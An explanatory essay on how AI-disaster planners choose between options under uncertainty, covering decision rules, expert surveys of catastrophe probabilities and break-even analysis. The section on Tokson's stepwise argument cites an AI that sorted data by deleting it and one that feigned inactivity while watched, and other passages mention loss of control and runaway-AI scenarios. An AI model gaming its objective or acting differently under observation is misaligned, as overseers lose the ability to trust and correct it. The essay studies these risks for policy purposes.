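# When AI preparedness should plan for the worst case and when it should not

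## What is a planner choosing between, and what is a worst case?

AI preparedness is the set of measures that governments, companies and public services take before an AI-related disaster to make it less likely, limit its damage or speed recovery. Some disasters are familiar, such as a criminal gang using AI to write software that locks a hospital out of its records. Others have never happened, such as a pandemic engineered with AI's help or an AI system that escapes human control, and experts disagree about how likely they are. Nobody has the money, staff or legal authority to prepare fully for all of them. The traditional advice to "plan for the worst" can mean several things, some of which cost far more than others.

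### What preparation looks like

Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* reports that attackers hit US health care harder than any other sector, and that AI increasingly helps them. *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber chief thinks AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in ransomware attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. In *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, recommends mostly ordinary defences: stronger log-ins, an inventory of equipment, prompt software updates and a plan for responding to an attack. It also points hospitals to guidance on downtime procedures, which let staff keep treating patients while the computers are off.

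A second measure is screening DNA orders. Biology laboratories buy custom DNA from companies, and some now print it on a benchtop machine. Screening means checking who the customer is and whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. AI makes this more pressing because it might supply the know-how that would-be attackers have lacked. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from one of the organisers. Ossoff (2026), a US senator writing to the White House, quoted the letter's warning of "a real possibility" that the old knowledge barriers will erode. On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. Recipients must buy from certified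 suppliers, who must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The rule does not cover privately funded laboratories.

AI developers can also limit who gets a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that pass questions on some risky topics to a weaker model. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Two months later it cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and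 toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic kept the split in the November versions, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted one, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These measures compete for resources, so money spent on DNA screening cannot go to vaccines. ASPR presents its goals for hospitals as a way to focus "limited resources" on the controls that reduce risk most, so it accepts that most hospitals will not do everything. The US standards agency NIST has to write the screening standards and test the screening software, but only if funding is available, as NTI notes. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on an account in *Science*, reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, called screening necessary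 but only one tool among many. She wanted more resources for vaccines, hospital readiness and other defences that would help against both natural and engineered pandemics. Limits on model releases use little public money, but they mean that a virologist with a legitimate question gets a worse answer.

### Options, futures and outcomes

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, usually lays out a choice as a table, which Helgeson (2018) describes in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*. The rows are the planner's options, and the columns are the possible futures, which theorists call states of nature. Each cell holds the outcome of choosing that option if that future occurs. In roulette, the rows are the bets and the columns are the slots where the ball can land.

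Filling in the columns is harder than it looks. Together they have to cover every contingency that matters, and each should describe the world apart from the planner's own choice. "The hospital survives the attack" makes a bad column, because whether the hospital survives depends on what it bought. "A gang attacks the hospital" is better. (Even that is not quite clean, since gangs may prefer badly defended hospitals.)

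One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. If L(a, s) is the loss from option a in future s, then option d dominates option c when L(d, s) ≤ L(c, s) for every s and L(d, s) < L(c, s) for at least one s. For example, if two backup services differ only in that one restores a hospital's records in a day and the other takes a week, the faster service dominates the slower one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, find near-consensus among researchers that a planner should discard dominated options, so long as identifying them takes no resources.

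A planner seldom has an option that is best in every case. Backups are better than extra nurses in a year with an attack but worse in a year without one, so neither dominates. The statistician Thomas Ferguson wrote in 1967 that situations with a single best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting".

### How much anyone knows about the odds

What a planner can do next depends on how much anyone knows about the chances of each future. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in 1937. He considered roulette not uncertain, life expectancy slightly uncertain, and the weather moderately uncertain. He wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the date at which a new invention would become obsolete.

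Balls in an urn, a device that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, help to separate the cases:

- The urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black. The chance of drawing red is one half, a known probability.
- The urn holds 100 balls, and all anyone knows is that between 20 and 80 are red. The chance lies somewhere from 0.2 to 0.8. This is bounded uncertainty.
- Nobody will disclose the mix, and the people who have studied the urn disagree about how its owner filled it. This is deep uncertainty: experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would give them.
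- Nobody knows what is in the urn. It might hold balls, or a scorpion. This is ignorance.

Researchers use "deep uncertainty" in different ways. Dominitz and Manski treat it as a synonym for "Knightian uncertainty", the older name for the case with no probabilities. Helgeson notes that applied researchers extend it to disagreement about which actions are available or how to value their results.

Planners can often work with bounded uncertainty. If a hazard kills between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000 of the 10 million people exposed to it, a health ministry can plan for 250 to 500 deaths. A cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having anywhere in that range. If the benefits could be as low as zero, the rule might not be worth its cost. The width of the range therefore matters a great deal. A range of 1.99% to 2% is as useful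 as a single number, but a range of 1% to 99% is barely more useful than no estimate.

Some economists deny that anything lies beyond this. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal how likely they think things are. The philosopher Jon Elster gave a good reply in 1983. Anyone could press a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is hard to see who would act on the answer. The fact that people can always produce a number doesn't show whether the number is worth using, and for AI this is still disputed.

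AI preparedness covers most of this range. Hospitals have a long record of attacks to count, and "highly likely by 2028" is close to a probability. "A real possibility" of eroding barriers to biological weapons is much vaguer. Experts disagree widely about the chance that people lose control of an AI system altogether. Ignorance poses a different problem, because a planner cannot write a column for a danger that nobody has thought of.

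People have to act anyway, and Keynes listed the habits they fall back on. They assume that the future will resemble the present, they assume that current prices and opinion already reflect what is coming, or they copy everyone else. He thought all three habits were liable to collapse. People rely on the first when they argue that because earlier technologies caused no catastrophe, AI will not cause one either.

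### What "planning for the worst" can mean

The mildest version of worst-case planning is to imagine the worst case in order to test a plan, which can be instructive even if nobody thinks the scenario is likely. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on such preparations in the AI industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, Anthropic, OpenAI and others were drawing up contingency plans and running scenarios of a runaway AI.

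Helgeson describes a more systematic form of the same exercise, a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The analysts began with the existing system and a standard for it, a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year. They modelled how that chance depends on rainfall and temperature, since more water is lost through evaporation and plants when the air is hotter. Then they worked backwards to find the combinations of warming and rainfall under which the system would fall short. They needed to ask climate scientists about likelihood only after this step, when the question was simply whether it would be too dry or wet enough.

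A planner can go further and keep the ability to respond to the worst case. For example, a hospital that maintains downtime procedures does a modest amount of ongoing training and paperwork so that it can cope if its computers fail, whether or not it expects them to.

The third version is to act now as if the worst case will happen. A government does this if it bars the public from advanced AI models because one of them might help cause a pandemic. It gives up the models' benefits immediately, and gains nothing in return if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Philosophers have proposed strict conditions under which such a policy is reasonable.

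People often confuse these meanings when they argue about preparedness. A scenario can be worth rehearsing without justifying a ban, so a case for rehearsing it is not enough to support a ban, and thinking a ban absurd is no reason to skip the rehearsal.

All three versions require the planner to decide which worst case to use. For any disaster, somebody can describe a worse one. The ransomware attack could come during a flu epidemic, then the power could fail, and then the basement with the backup generator could flood. Planners have to stop somewhere, so a worst case is the most harmful outcome a planner thinks is plausible enough to consider.

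Dominitz and Manski describe two ways to choose the wrong set of futures. One is "incredible certitude", where the planner leaves out futures that could well happen, so options that would help in them wrongly look dominated. The other is what they call nihilism, where the planner disregards credible information and admits almost any future, so useless options remain under consideration because they would help in some far-fetched one. They want a "realistic" set of futures, but acknowledge that "realistic" is also vague. Evidence can narrow the set, but the planner must still judge which futures to include.

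The DNA policy's 50-nucleotide threshold reflects a judgment of this kind. 王 reported Kevin Esvelt of MIT's point that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. The threshold therefore doesn't stop an attacker with the skill and patience to do this, whether or not the drafters intended that.

### An invented example

Suppose a government has three options and considers three futures plausible. The figures below are losses in arbitrary units, so smaller is better.

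| Option | Calm future | Serious incident | Catastrophe-prone future |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special preparation | 0 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Resilience package | 50 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Heavy restriction | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

These numbers illustrate how the decision rules disagree. They are not estimates, and different numbers would give different verdicts.

In the calm future, AI causes no great harm. In the second, there is a serious but limited incident, such as a wave of attacks that shuts hospitals for weeks. In the third, there is a danger of catastrophe, and how much harm it does depends on the government's preparations. This future is called "catastrophe-prone" rather than "catastrophe" because a column has to describe the world apart from the government's choice.

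No special preparation means carrying on with whatever already exists. Its loss in the calm future is counted as zero, and the other losses are measured from that baseline. The incident causes a loss of 200, and the catastrophe causes a loss of 10,000 when nothing reduces the damage.

The resilience package represents measures that help a society absorb harm, keep working and recover, such as hospital defences, rehearsed routines for working when systems are down, backups for power and water, and medical stocks. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience agenda for US critical infrastructure, where they see AI being adopted faster than its risks can be guarded against. In the example, the package costs 50 whether or not anything happens. Remaining damage adds 50 in an incident, for a total of 100, and 5,950 in a catastrophe, for a total of 6,000. The package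 helps a lot in an incident but leaves most of the harm in a catastrophe.

Heavy restriction means keeping advanced AI out of general use, a far more drastic step than the biology safeguards on Fable. Most of the 4,000 is the loss to people from delayed treatments, research that nobody does, and higher prices. The example assumes that restriction completely prevents the serious incident, so the loss is the same in the first two futures. In the third, some developers evade the rules, which adds 1,000 in damage. The 4,000 is probably the most contestable figure in the table, because a reader who expects little good from AI would put it much lower.

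Using a common unit also assumes that deaths, money and delayed cures can be added up, and that the unprepared catastrophe is exactly fifty times as bad as the unprepared incident. Many people would reject that, but they would then need another way to compare the cells.

Each option is best in one future, so none is dominated. Without the third column, the catastrophe-prone future, heavy restriction would do worse than both other options in every remaining future. The case for heavy restriction therefore depends entirely on judging the catastrophe-prone future plausible enough to include.

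The table contains no probabilities. There are four well-known ways to choose from it, and only the first has to have them:

- Maximising expected value: multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total (here, the lowest expected loss).
- Maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
- Minimax regret, which British grid planners call least worst regret: choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what an option yields in a given future and what the best option would have yielded there.
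- Seeking a robust plan: choose a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is the best in none of them.

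## How well can the chance of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

Under any of the four rules, someone has to argue that a future is plausible enough to get a column, usually by giving a number. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post to attack it, then restates it as a chance "by 2030", six years earlier than the original forecast. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but that phrase could mean 1% or 40%. The estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) range from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that doom is much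 less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

### What surveys and forecasters report

Survey researchers at least specify the event and the date, and they ask many people. The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute's standing panel began with over 300 AI experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with strong records at short-range political and economic prediction) and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. Panellists answered once assuming that AI progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and once assuming that progress is rapid and AI matches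 or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. They also forecast the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, for each kind of AI risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts gave catastrophe by 2030 an average probability of at least 10% if nobody takes extra measures.

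Two older exercises by the Forecasting Research Institute are useful for comparison. In late 2022, the institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and describes that exercise in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

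| Source | Event | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100bn damage, by 2050 | Experts; superforecasters; public | Medians 62%; 70%; 35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | Experts | Median 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| Same | Same, by 2050 | Experts | 1% if slow, 5% if rapid |
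| Same | Same, by 2100 | Experts | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, by 2030 | Experts | Mean 21.5% (95% confidence interval for the mean: 16.9% to 26.4%) |
| 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction, by 2100 | AI experts | Median 3%, middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Same | Same | Superforecasters | Median 0.38%, middle half from near zero to 1% |
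| Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people | AI-caused existential catastrophe, by 2100 | Concerned experts; sceptics | 20%; 0.12% |

In 2026 superforecasters thought the smaller disaster slightly more likely than experts did, but in 2022 their median for extinction was about an eighth of the experts'. So both groups expect AI to do serious damage by mid-century, and they disagree mainly about whether the damage could grow until it threatens everyone. The gap between the camps of 22 is far larger, more than 160-fold, but the organisers picked those people because they disagreed.

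A planner can't remove the uncertainty by finding the right expert, either. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How much the wording matters

Saeri and colleagues count a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, while the institute counts it as its smaller disaster. The institute's event should be more likely, because 50 deaths are enough to meet its definition. The institute's experts gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one in four chance of happening by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031. Yet the Delphi experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave the harder event a 21.5% chance by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. Part of the difference arises because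 one figure is a mean and the other a median, and because Saeri and colleagues also counted political damage. Part of it is probably due to who answered, since the Delphi experts rated only risks within their own specialities and some had nominated themselves.

Phrasing can change estimates far more than that. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament polled the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% with one wording of the question and 1 in 15 million with another.

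Some errors come from how survey results are reported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. It reported their average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected this after a reader complained, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The University of Queensland (2026) announced the Delphi result as at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. But the experts had given that figure for each of 18 separate risks, and nobody asked them for an overall probability. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they overlapped almost completely, it could be not much above 20%.

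Even a short-term political forecast needs exact terms. The institute's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

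Asking researchers which policy they favour doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour this whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or at 50%.

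### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a government must justify limiting people's freedom, and that a forecaster can supply that justification only from past cases, a model or a proven record, none of which AI forecasters have. They don't object to giving odds for one-off events as such.

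A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of many similar drivers. The insurer has to judge which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anybody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

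Asteroid impacts are an example of a danger with a usable model. Scientists have never observed an impact that ended a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Researchers have no comparable way to estimate the frequency of a global catastrophe from today's AI incidents.

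The remaining check on an estimate is the forecaster's record, but a record would have to be very long to show errors about small chances. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly. The other does too, except that they report 1% for anything less likely, even a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and this 1% floor is replaced by a floor of ε, the two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events, and only slightly on each. Their average scores then differ by around ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule, which are two standard ways of scoring forecasts. Differences that small are hard to tell apart from luck until there are about 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶ forecasts, respectively. With a floor of 1%, that means a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule or a trillion under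 the Brier rule.

Those enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions. If all the questions were about one-in-a-million events, the second forecaster's estimates would quickly prove too high, because 1,000 forecasts of 1% imply about ten events and almost certainly none would happen. But this test helps only if skill at predicting other rare events carries over to AI, and nobody knows whether it does.

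Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of an AI catastrophe tend to be too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study it or become forecasters of it. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who forecasts 0% for an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the top of their range.

They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the danger is negligible. Their argument doesn't fully support this conclusion. As a reader pointed out beneath the essay, their claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is itself an estimate about something unprecedented. They also set aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict others has the burden of proof. That may be a good political principle, but it isn't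 evidence that the danger is small.

### Estimating the steps separately

The law professor Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments already regulate dangers they can't measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent, which implies a median of at least 10%. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, cites a median of about 5% from a large survey. These figures are hard to reconcile, and if they come from the same survey, they must come from different questions.

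Tokson also claims that extinction by AI has precedents if it is broken into steps. The first step is the arrival of AI that is generally more capable than people, and its precedents are the fields where machines already outperform them. The second is such an AI working against human interests. Precedents include a system that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it and another that pretended to be inactive while researchers were watching. The third is extinction, for which Tokson points to species wiped out by invading species or by humans, who have raised the extinction rate to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the probabilities together.

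The precedents are more informative for some steps than for others. Machines keep overtaking people in new fields, which is fairly direct evidence about capability. The data-sorting story shows that AI systems can pursue the wrong goal, but a forecaster needs to know how often a very capable system would do so without anyone correcting it. The extinction figures have a similar gap because they count only the species that died out. The forecaster needs the share of less capable species that die out after meeting a more capable one, and many species have so far survived contact with humans.

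An invented example shows how the errors multiply. Suppose the precedents support these ranges:

- People build AI that is generally more capable than they are: 50% to 90%.
- If so, it acts against human interests and nobody corrects it in time: 10% to 50%.
- If both happen, humanity dies out: 2% to 50%.

Multiplying the low ends gives 0.1%, and multiplying the high ends gives 22.5%. The top of the final range is 225 times the bottom because the ratios of high end to low end at each step also multiply (1.8 × 5 × 25).

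This test is harsh because it assumes that every step is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and three steps that are each uncertain by a factor of 3 would typically give a product uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 7, instead of 3³, or 27. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who thinks institutions usually cope will give low estimates at several steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that a follow-up to the 2022 tournament traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

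A chain of conditional probabilities can also leave out a route to catastrophe. One set of estimates published by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance that AI causes a million deaths if superintelligence arrives, and a 20% chance that it does so otherwise. The total chance of a million deaths is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. A chain that ran only through superintelligence would have given 28%. *How likely are various precursors of existential risk* records another remark about AI from the same exercise, in which a forecaster admits to swinging between 0.2% and 20%.

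Tokson is right that the precedents provide some evidence, but multiplying probabilities based on them doesn't produce a number that would settle the dispute. The exercise does show which steps contribute most to the uncertainty. In the invented example, learning the first step's probability exactly would only cut the final spread from 225-fold to 125-fold. Narrowing the last step's to between 10% and 20% would cut it to 18-fold, so research on that step would be much more useful.

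### Writing the disaster first

Both sides of this dispute assume that planners already know which disasters to estimate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that identifying those disasters is the harder problem with AI, and borrows a method from terrorism insurance. A US programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One scenario specifies the street corner in Atlanta where a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium, along with the amount of explosive, the time of day and the wind. Insurers can estimate their losses from these details because they know which buildings and workers they cover downwind.

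That exercise mainly collects losses. Carpenter and colleagues want probabilities as well, in a repeating cycle:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. The story names the actors and what each does, and ideally includes a point at which somebody could have stopped it.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
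3. Meanwhile, the underwriters keep updating their estimates for disasters that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates.
5. It publishes the story and the revised estimate, then starts on another story.

If λ is the yearly frequency of a type of event and ξ is its average loss, the expected yearly loss is λξ, and the agency adds this up over observed and imagined events. An analyst who doesn't speculate notices an imagined risk only with probability π, and so leaves out (1 − π)λξ on average. If an event would happen once a century and cost $50 billion, its expected loss is $500 million a year, and an analyst with a 30% chance of noticing it would miss $350 million of that on average. Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate also underestimates how variable the losses are, and that speculation helps most in the early rounds.

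These proofs use the speculators' own estimate as the benchmark, so they mostly show that a sum gets smaller when somebody leaves terms out. They don't show that the underwriters' λ for an AI-designed pandemic would be any better than a guess. The model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that those errors average out to zero, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny is true of AI forecasts.

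Carpenter and colleagues consider what happens if frightened underwriters overestimate a scenario's probability. The inflated estimate could push the total past a "red line" at which a regulator bans or delays AI, and an analyst who had never thought of the scenario might do better. Carpenter and colleagues propose keeping the writers and the underwriters apart, so that the underwriters can give a lurid story a low probability. This seems sensible, because people tend to find a detailed story more believable even though each added detail can only make it less likely. But they assume in their model that the underwriters are sceptical about the biggest calamities.

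Nobody has yet tried the full method on AI with real underwriters. The basic model also treats disasters as independent, although an attack on the power grid could also shut down hospitals and banks, and a newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks. Published stories might give criminals ideas or show a misaligned AI what its overseers are watching for. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that the best way to find out whether the idea is useless is to try it. Even if the probability estimates turn out to be poor, the stories could be worth writing, because a hospital or security agency can use them to rehearse the moments when someone could have intervened.

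### What a planner can defend

A planner can defend a range of estimates if it specifies the event and the date. For an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, a range of 35% to 70% covers the medians of the public, the experts and the superforecasters. For AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, the experts' medians run from 2% to 10% depending on the pace of progress, and individual answers will vary much more widely. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the range must run from roughly 0.1% to 20% to include both camps of informed people, and a much narrower range would favor one of them.

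If a precaution is worth its cost even at a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, a planner can adopt it without resolving the dispute over whether the chance is 0.1% or 20%. If it is worth its cost only above 5%, the planner has to judge whether the chance is that high.

The planner also has to state which precautions are assumed in the range. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. A government can't use a low estimate made on that basis as a reason not to prepare, because the estimate depends on governments preparing. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for two sets of answers, and the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities fell to 12% when the experts assumed that practical, cost-effective measures would be taken. But each expert may have imagined different measures.

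Some of the uncertainty will shrink on its own. The experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are about five times higher if progress to 2030 is rapid, and by 2030 it will be clear whether it was. The panel's cybercrime forecasts can be checked sooner. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the institute's median expert forecast $25 billion for 2026 with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. Accurate forecasts would be a reason to trust the panel on ordinary harms, though not on extinction.

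Other evidence would take money to collect. Experiments can test individual steps, such as whether AI gives an amateur real help with a biological weapon. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams playing terrorists planned attacks, and access to a language model made little difference. Models have improved so much since then that the result is out of date, but repeating the exercise with each generation would reveal a trend. Incident records and outside checks on developers' own risk ratings would help with the step about control. Giving the same catastrophe stories to several teams of underwriters who can't confer would also be fairly cheap. If their estimates differed a thousandfold, planners would know not to rely on the method for probabilities, though estimates that agreed could still all be wrong.

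## What does expected value recommend, and where does it fail?

A planner who can put a probability on every future can maximise expected value, which in a table of losses means choosing the option with the smallest expected loss. If p(s) is the probability of future s and L(a, s) is the loss from option a in that future, the expected loss from option a is

E[L(a)] = Σ p(s) × L(a, s), added up over all the futures.

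In the invented example, suppose the serious incident has a 10% chance and the catastrophe-prone future has a chance of p. The calm future gets the rest, 0.9 − p. The expected losses are:

- No special preparation: 0.1 × 200 + 10,000p = 20 + 10,000p
- Resilience package: 50(0.9 − p) + 0.1 × 100 + 6,000p = 55 + 5,950p
- Heavy restriction: 4,000(1 − p) + 5,000p = 4,000 + 1,000p

If p is zero, the package loses 55 on average and no preparation loses only 20, so the government shouldn't buy the package. The package does better than no preparation once p passes 35/4,050, or about 0.86%. Heavy restriction beats the package only when p is above 3,945/4,950, or about 80%. A minister who puts p at 2% and one who puts it at 50% should therefore both choose the package, and they don't need to agree on p to do so.

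Now make every loss in the catastrophe column 100 times larger and leave the rest of the table alone.

| Catastrophe column | No preparation is best | Resilience is best | Restriction is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | p below 0.86% | 0.86% to 80% | above 80% |
| 100 times larger | p below 0.009% | 0.009% to 3.8% | above 3.8% |

At p = 5%, the package has the best expected value under the original figures, but heavy restriction does under the new ones. Changing the assumed size of a disaster can therefore change which option is best, even when the probability of disaster stays the same.

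Real estimates of the cost of human extinction can differ by a factor of about 100, depending on how they value a life. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on how people might lose control of AI, prices extinction at $487 trillion to $600 trillion. The low figure is the world's total wealth, and the high one follows the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued a life at $50,000. US agencies value an American life at $7 million or more. At $7 million each, eight billion deaths would come to $56,000 trillion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that the formula separates likelihood from severity "without calibrating either".

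### Breaking even

A planner who doesn't trust any single estimate can still work out how large the unknown quantity would have to be for a measure to be worth taking. This is break-even analysis, and the switching points above are break-even probabilities. The planner then only has to judge whether the true value is above or below the break-even point.

The earlier example of a $100 million cybersecurity rule passes this test because even its lowest plausible benefit exceeds its cost. The same test can also rule out a precaution. If a technology costs $500 million and brings benefits of at least $600 million, it fails to justify a ban. But if the costs and the benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, the test cannot settle the decision.

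Break-even analysis can also show which danger a measure's value depends on. If the catastrophe-prone future were impossible, the resilience package would be worth buying only if the chance of the serious incident were above one in three. At 10%, the incident alone doesn't justify the package. Officials who want to avoid arguing about catastrophe could ask the easier question of whether one in three is a reasonable estimate for a wave of attacks that shuts hospitals for weeks.

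### Two attempts at real numbers

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied US agencies' usual methods to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 17% chance of at least one, or 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

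They then valued a package of precautions against all three dangers:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over a decade.
2. It cuts the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package saves 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
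5. The benefit comes at the end of the decade, and discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

So the package passes, even though the calculation ignores everyone outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. With a higher value of life and a lower discount rate as well, the benefits would be over 20 times the costs.

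Step 2 is the weak one. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They don't measure this fraction, and probably nobody could. Given their other assumptions, the package breaks even at about 1 in 1,600, so a reader who thinks 1 in 5,000 is more accurate should not be persuaded.

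The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed were much more hopeful about precautions. They thought practical measures would take 9 percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 points off the chance of one from misaligned AI. But the survey required only a million deaths for a catastrophe, so we can infer little from the answers about disasters thousands of times larger.

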